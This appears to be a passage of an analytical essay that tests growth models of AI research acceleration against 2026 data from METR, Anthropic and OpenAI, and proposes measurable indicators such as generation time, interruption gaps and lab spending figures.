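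Small changes in definition can matter even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's own measure over the same period. As models approach human reliability at every length, the two reliability curves become hard to separate, and the point where they cross can shift enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses one such result, a horizon of about 840,000 years for Claude Opus 4.5. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as those METR timed, the same model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

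METR's own standard measure is much more stable than that. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most reasonable changes to the analysis keep the results within the published margins of error, which are very wide. The results depend more on which tasks are chosen than on the statistical method.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that measuring acceleration requires a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is on a thermometer, and that nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Lewis accepts that benchmark scores usually rank models in the right order, but a ranking cannot show whether the steps between models are getting bigger.

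The safest measure for testing growth models is probably the amount of resources a fixed job requires, such as the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. Halving that amount means the same thing at every level, and infinite efficiency would mean doing the job with no resources. The measure is narrow, though, because a company can get very good at an old job that no longer matters to its research.

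### Tests that can discriminate

The table shows what five kinds of model predict. "Gap" is the percentage by which a system trails its uninterrupted path after pausing and then resuming where it left off.

| Test | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Super-exponential without singularity | Saturating | Overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Constant | Rises, and its reciprocal falls in a straight line to zero | Rises, but is finite at every date | May rise at first, then falls to zero | Falls below zero after a peak |
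| Elasticity of improvement | 1 | Constant, above 1 | Above 1, usually falling towards 1 | Falls below 1 | Falls below 1 before the peak |
| Generation time | Constant, if each trip brings the same percentage gain | Shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite | Reaches a floor or shrinks too slowly | Can follow any pattern | Can follow any pattern; the delay in the negative feedback matters more |
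| Compute and staff held fixed | Growth rate holds steady if feedback alone drives it | Growth rate keeps rising | Growth rate keeps rising | Growth eventually stops | Growth stops, then reverses |
| Gap after an interruption | Stays the same | Widens | Widens | May widen at first, then closes | Changes sign, then closes if the swings die out |
| Oscillation about the trend | None | None | None | None | One or more swings |

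The growth rate separates the models sooner than the level does, as it did for population. At year 3 the hyperbola and the exponential in the first example have the same value, but the hyperbola is growing at 14.3 per cent a year and the exponential at 11.9 per cent. Measurement error limits this advantage. If each yearly figure is uncertain by 2 per cent, one year's growth is uncertain by about 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two growth rates. Averaging growth over years 3 to 6 reduces the uncertainty to about 0.9 points, and over that period the hyperbola's growth averages 18.7 per cent a year, while the exponential's remains 11.9 per cent.

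A rising growth rate can also come from rising inputs. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, found that horizons had gone from growing about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It attributed the change to companies spending a larger share of their computing on reinforcement learning, and it predicted that growth would slow once that share could not rise much further. If that explanation is right, the acceleration happened without self-improvement. In a breakdown that Tadepalli uses, better algorithms account for about 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons (range 31 to 71 per cent), and extra computing for the rest.

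Holding compute and staff fixed is therefore the most direct test of whether acceleration sustains itself. No leading company will freeze its budget for an experiment, but one could run a smaller version. It could give two similar teams the same chips and the same number of people, then give one team an older AI model and the other a newer one. The difference in their progress would show how much the newer model adds to research. But a few weeks on one project would probably provide little evidence about the slow steps, such as training the next large model.

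Generation time is the most direct test for a singularity. Suppose the first two trips round the loop take 12 and 8 months. If each trip takes a third less time than the last, the next two take 5.3 and 3.6 months, and infinitely many trips fit into three years. If the trips are approaching a floor of 6 months, the next two take 6.7 and 6.2 months. The two patterns first differ at the third trip. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning. Release dates are a poor substitute, because a company can release models more often with less improvement in each.

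The interruption test follows from Burtsev's result that small disturbances die out when the reproduction number is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. If all research stops for six months at year 3, A stays 5.8 per cent below its original path permanently under the exponential model. Under the hyperbolic model, the gap is 7 per cent when research resumes and grows to 20 per cent at year 8 and 33 per cent at year 9.

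Real interruptions are harder to interpret. A company that pauses can copy its rivals' ideas when it restarts, and the new chips it ordered keep arriving during the pause. Both would close the gap even if the company's own loop were strong. Nobody can observe the path the company would have taken without the pause, either. At a doubling time of four months, an 11-day halt like OpenAI's in September would leave a gap of about 6 per cent, too small for any current measure of capability to detect.

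Oscillation is useful mainly as evidence of delayed negative feedback, since none of the other models predicts it. But AI progress jumps when companies release models, and jumps followed by quiet months can look like oscillation. A convincing case would need several oscillations and a known delay of about the length required to produce them.

Most of these tests separate accelerating models from the rest. Only the first three can help distinguish hyperbolic growth from super-exponential growth without a singularity, and of those, only generation time points to a physical reason for the difference.

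### Trammell's experiment with groups of agents

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time. His example is speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model with public code. The experimenters would measure how progress depends on the number of agents, and find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. They would then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and measure how far that point moves, which is the quantity his model needs.

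The result would also be evidence about λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many agents should improve the code about four times as fast. Trammell stresses that the design has to separate this effect from ideas getting harder to find. A large group uses up the easy improvements sooner and spends the rest of its time on harder ones, so simply comparing the groups at the end would make λ look too low. Starting equal groups from older and newer versions of the code would help measure separately how much harder ideas become to find.

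The allocation of chips needs similar care. If every agent brings its own computing power for experiments, the study measures the combined effect of labour and computing. If all groups share a fixed supply, it measures how soon experiments become the bottleneck. Running both versions would provide evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution on which earlier estimates disagreed.

The main likely error in using NanoGPT as evidence is to make AI research look easier to speed up than it is at full scale, because each attempt takes little compute, the score is clear, and agents may have seen published solutions during their own training.

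### The figures laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues break the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors whose product must be above 1:

1. the return to research;
2. the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by one per cent;
3. the percentage by which capability rises when the efficiency of algorithms rises by one per cent.

If AI did all the research and research effort rose in proportion to efficiency, the second and third factors would multiply to 1, and only the earlier condition would remain, that the return, λ/β, must exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider the second factor the hardest to measure and ask for a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity.

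For the first factor, they want companies to publish the computing used to train models since 2024, and their spending on research staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. They found no data on spending on these AI systems. The growth rate of research effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. Suppose staff take 30 per cent of the budget and grow at 60 per cent a year, experiments take 60 per cent and grow at 120 per cent, and AI systems take 10 per cent and grow at 300 per cent, all continuously compounded. Research effort then grows at 120 per cent a year, and the AI systems contribute a quarter of that growth with a tenth of the budget.

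This method assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, so that each input's share reflects its value to research. In a fast-changing industry, the shares may instead reflect managers' expectations or which chips they could get. Estimating the return as the ratio of two growth rates also assumes steady growth. When progress is accelerating, including at the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, the ratio is lower than the true return because efficiency growth has not yet caught up with research effort.

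Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how well staff and experiments can replace each other by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which they admit would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of people would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. But managers would be guessing about conditions they have never worked in, and those currently short of chips might overestimate how much extra chips would help.

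### Indicators of automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people can oversee it. These seven say the most about the feedback loop:

| Indicator | What it could show | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | How fast software is improving | Developers may train models for the test |
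| Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | How much AI adds to research | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Staff surveys | Which kinds of work AI speeds up | People may overestimate the time they save |
| Tracking of researchers' time | Where people are still the bottleneck | Hours do not show how valuable the work was |
| Defects in AI-generated work | How much AI research survives checking | Some defects come to light late or never |
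| Division of computing between uses | Growth in the supply of AI research labour | Many jobs fit more than one category |
| Computing as a share of research spending | A shift from people to machines | Larger training runs raise the share too |

The defect rate comes closest to measuring Burtsev's closure, the fraction of AI's potential help that reaches later systems. The other indicators mostly track automation, and progress can slow even when automation is heavy. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend using the metrics together because none tracks automation or its effects perfectly. For instance, rising spending on AI researchers would be much better evidence of a strong loop if computing costs for a fixed score were also falling faster each year.

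Some of the figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the industry, while outside researchers estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources. Totals would include improvements that spread between companies, which a single company's figures miss.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has begun publishing figures on its contributors' productivity, AI's role in its development work and its ability to oversee AI agents, but has not proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. Without levels chosen in advance, people who favour different growth models can each read the same figure as support for their own. METR has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic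 in October 2026.

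## Reading the measurements of 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested their condition for self-sustaining acceleration against the available data and concluded that AI research had probably not met it. Over the next three months, METR, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures showing that AI was improving faster than before. Both findings can be right, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still double the pace of progress.

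### The September calibration

The three factors in the condition must multiply to more than 1, and their product plays the same role as Burtsev's reproduction number. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.0 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, at 158.6.

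The return to research was set at 1. Estimates from 2024 suggested that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and staff and computing for experiments grew at about the same rate.

Among past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 index points, which is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. The calculation assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds as much as doubling training compute, so it also uses 6.5 for the response of capability to better algorithms.

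Researchers had almost no evidence of how much research effort increases with capability, so they calculated how large the increase would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra index point would have to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. This is because gaining one point takes about a 15 per cent improvement in algorithms and, with a return of 1, keeping up the pace of improvement afterwards takes about 15 per cent more research effort.

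Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this standard, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

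The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Product of the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Staff supply only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

The tenfold figure, a published estimate for the whole process of building a model, is enough to reverse the result. A narrower measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's predictions, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate would instead raise the gain needed to 18 per cent per point.

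The last row uses one estimate that staff salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Quadrupling staff output then raises total research effort by only about 59 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Errors in estimating productivity therefore probably make the loop look stronger than it is, while errors in estimating the return to research could make it look stronger or weaker.

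The same paper offers a second way to estimate the missing factor, from the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems. Older data suggest that a gain of one index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI systems doing research. If AI systems take a tenth of the budget, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. For one point to add 15 per cent, AI systems would have to take at least half the budget.

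Directly testing how much one point is worth would also be hard. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7, so a one-point difference between two models is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

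### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic progress and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff members. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's findings at length.

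From October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that the use of AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

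The pace can double while the loop is still below the threshold. In the microphone example, a loop gain of g multiplied the sound by 1/(1 - g). In the September model, the same formula applies to the growth rate of capability, as long as staff and computing power keep growing at steady rates. A gain of 0.56 would eventually make capability grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would with no loop, and growth would then stay at that rate.

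The formula can also be used to estimate the loop gain from a measured acceleration. If AI feedback caused all of the acceleration and growth has already settled at its new rate, a 1.9-fold acceleration implies a loop gain of 0.47. METR's lowest and highest figures, 1.3 and 3, imply gains of 0.23 and 0.67. All three gains are below 1. But growth would probably take more than a year to settle, so the true gain could be higher, possibly above 1, in which case the growth rate would keep rising.

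More training compute is an unlikely explanation for the acceleration. In the September model, the index rises by about 17 points a year when algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. To double that rate with the same algorithmic progress, training compute would have to grow about 60-fold a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Faster growth in staff or in computing for experiments remains a possible explanation, since either would speed up research without any feedback.

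A one-off advance is harder to rule out. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and Infobae adds a warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of forum comments, redraws METR's graph with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That version also fits the data well, and it would put the loop gain at no more than about 0.39 once growth had settled.

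The public record alone is even weaker evidence of a lasting change in the growth rate. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump. The case for a lasting change depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that saying exactly what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

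METR's figures count against a single unbroken exponential since 2024. They are compatible with a hyperbola, super-exponential growth without a singularity, a switch to a faster exponential, and the early part of an S-curve. Comparing average growth before and after October 2025 cannot distinguish between them, because it does not show whether the growth rate was still rising a year later.

### OpenAI's falling loss

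In November, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, which covers only pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss is better.

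OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that recent models have gone below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for its models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same text from its codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

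The acceleration is striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute lowers loss by less than the previous one did.

But part of the contrast comes from how slow the earlier period was. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as the first fitted line falls over its whole length. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved greatly over those years, mainly through reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, which this measure leaves out. The sevenfold figure therefore compares fast progress in pretraining with a period when pretraining had nearly stalled, and does not mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

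OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to a footnote reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The company also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) adds detail to that explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the codename for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then train several larger models in quick succession with computing power it had not been using for pretraining. If its training runs had fallen two years behind a trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, catching up would mean a 20-fold increase in their size.

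Gw presents this as the leading explanation, not as established fact. It accounts for both the date and size of the break without any feedback, and it agrees with the company's footnote. On present evidence, it is the best explanation of most of the fall. If it is right, the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Measurement problems could add to the contrast. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so failing to correct for the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026. But the change came almost two years before February 2026, so it could not have caused a break in that month. Thezvi reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

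Loss is also a poor scale for detecting a singularity because it cannot fall below a floor set by the unpredictability of the text. If a scaling law holds and loss keeps falling in a straight line, the amount of computing that would explain the fall becomes infinite on the day the line reaches the floor. This infinity also comes from the choice of measure, and in practice the decline would have to slow before loss reached the floor.

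Other companies have begun to publish comparable figures. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released on 4 December, presents Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

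OpenAI suggests that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". It bases this on mathematics, where a model with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly began solving long-open problems. That is a reason to expect feedback to strengthen, but the 2026 curve does not measure that feedback.

### Longer tasks

Growth in time horizons has accelerated too. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven. Yearly growth has therefore risen from about 3.3-fold to eightfold. The doubling time has shortened by a factor of 1.75, close to the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's index.

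The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both measures depend on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Horizons may also accelerate without any self-improvement.

Epoch AI found that three of the four capability measures it examined had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The result held across four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. People developed reasoning models as a new technique, so this acceleration fits a succession of S-curves at least as well as it fits a self-improvement loop.

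Progress on everyday work may be slower than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark over the messy tasks of real work.

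If that gap is real, it favours the model in which narrow capabilities accelerate before broad ones. A strong loop would still be possible, because much of AI research consists of neat tasks with measurable results. But research also requires messier work, such as choosing which experiments to run and interpreting unclear results.

### Code written and research speeded up

The largest figures for AI's contribution to research come from the companies' own staff and code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives a later staff estimate from METR's investigation. Together with METR's estimate of the pace of progress, the figures are:

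| Measure at Anthropic | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 |
| Staff estimate of their own output | With AI against without it, March 2026 | 4 |
| Staff estimate of their own output | With AI against without it, October 2026 | 12 |
| Growth of capability | Since October 2025 against before | 1.9 |

Only the last row measures how fast the models are improving, and its figure is by far the smallest. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. METR treated the twelvefold estimate as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. The estimate came from quick answers staff gave in informal polls, and a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

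METR (2026) warns that lines of code are difficult to translate into research productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attempted an estimate by assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Under that assumption, all of the standard economic models he examined imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if coding contributes a third of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the estimate is too high if AI writes longer code for the same task or code that matters less.

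That last possibility is likely. Anthropic describes staff using Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of AI research.

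Anthropic's direct tests of Claude's research ability are more informative. The company regularly asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. This is strong evidence that AI can do well-defined optimisation, the kind of task where Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts.

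The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. The trend is useful, but the 64 per cent does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general, because the sample included only moments when people did badly and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

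In another experiment, AI agents worked on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two people closed 23 per cent in about a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Under Burtsev's definitions, such a discovery has high potential but low closure, because little of it reaches the next generation.

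Company reports do not always exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* records METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration of research at the time.

Outside the AI companies, software releases have also grown less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Activity thus rose to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, so a one per cent rise in activity brought about a quarter of a per cent more releases. This elasticity is probably an underestimate, because 180 per cent is the top of the range.

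Some step after coding must have held releases back. Anthropic expects the same in its own work, where it predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. Releases are not research results, and an AI laboratory can use a tool internally without releasing anything. But the finding counts against any model that treats a rise in code as an equal rise in research effort. A strong self-improvement loop remains possible if AI also takes over reviewing, testing and deployment. Anthropic has already added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

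### Updating the calibration

The newer productivity figures do not clearly raise the estimate of 9 per cent per index point. Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive in March 2026 and twelve times as productive in October. Dprkay reads a trend of 29 index points a year from METR's graph, or about 17 points over those seven months. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's, the threefold rise in the staff's estimates is about 7 per cent per point. That is no higher than the earlier estimate, although surveys this weak could easily fail to show an increase.

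The return to research is more uncertain than before. In the September model, a rise of 29 points a year with training compute growing 4.5-fold implies that algorithms are now improving about 19-fold a year, up from 2.3-fold before October 2025. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return would be 2.7, the gain needed would fall to 6 per cent per point, and the loop would be above the threshold.

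But research effort has almost certainly grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their growth rate for research effort because they did not know how large the share was. If total effort, including the work of AI systems, also grew 19-fold in a year, the return is still 1 and the threshold stays at 15 per cent. A one-off advance would also make the return look too high for a while. The acceleration therefore makes the missing spending figures more important, and putting the new growth rate into the formula with the old estimate of effort is a mistake.

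The September conclusion is still probably correct, because METR's doubling and both staff surveys fit a loop gain of about a half when the return is 1. A return of just over 2 would overturn that conclusion. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident in the result.

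The generation time shows no clear sign of shrinking. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, and gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs in 2026. By gw's estimate, five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2. Anthropic finished training runs in July, in August or September, and in September or October, which might suggest a faster cycle. However, Dprkay thinks some of Anthropic's unreleased models were different versions of models it had already released, so these dates may not mark separate cycles. These rough outside estimates fit faster growth with a minimum generation time better than hyperbolic growth, which requires cycles to keep getting shorter.
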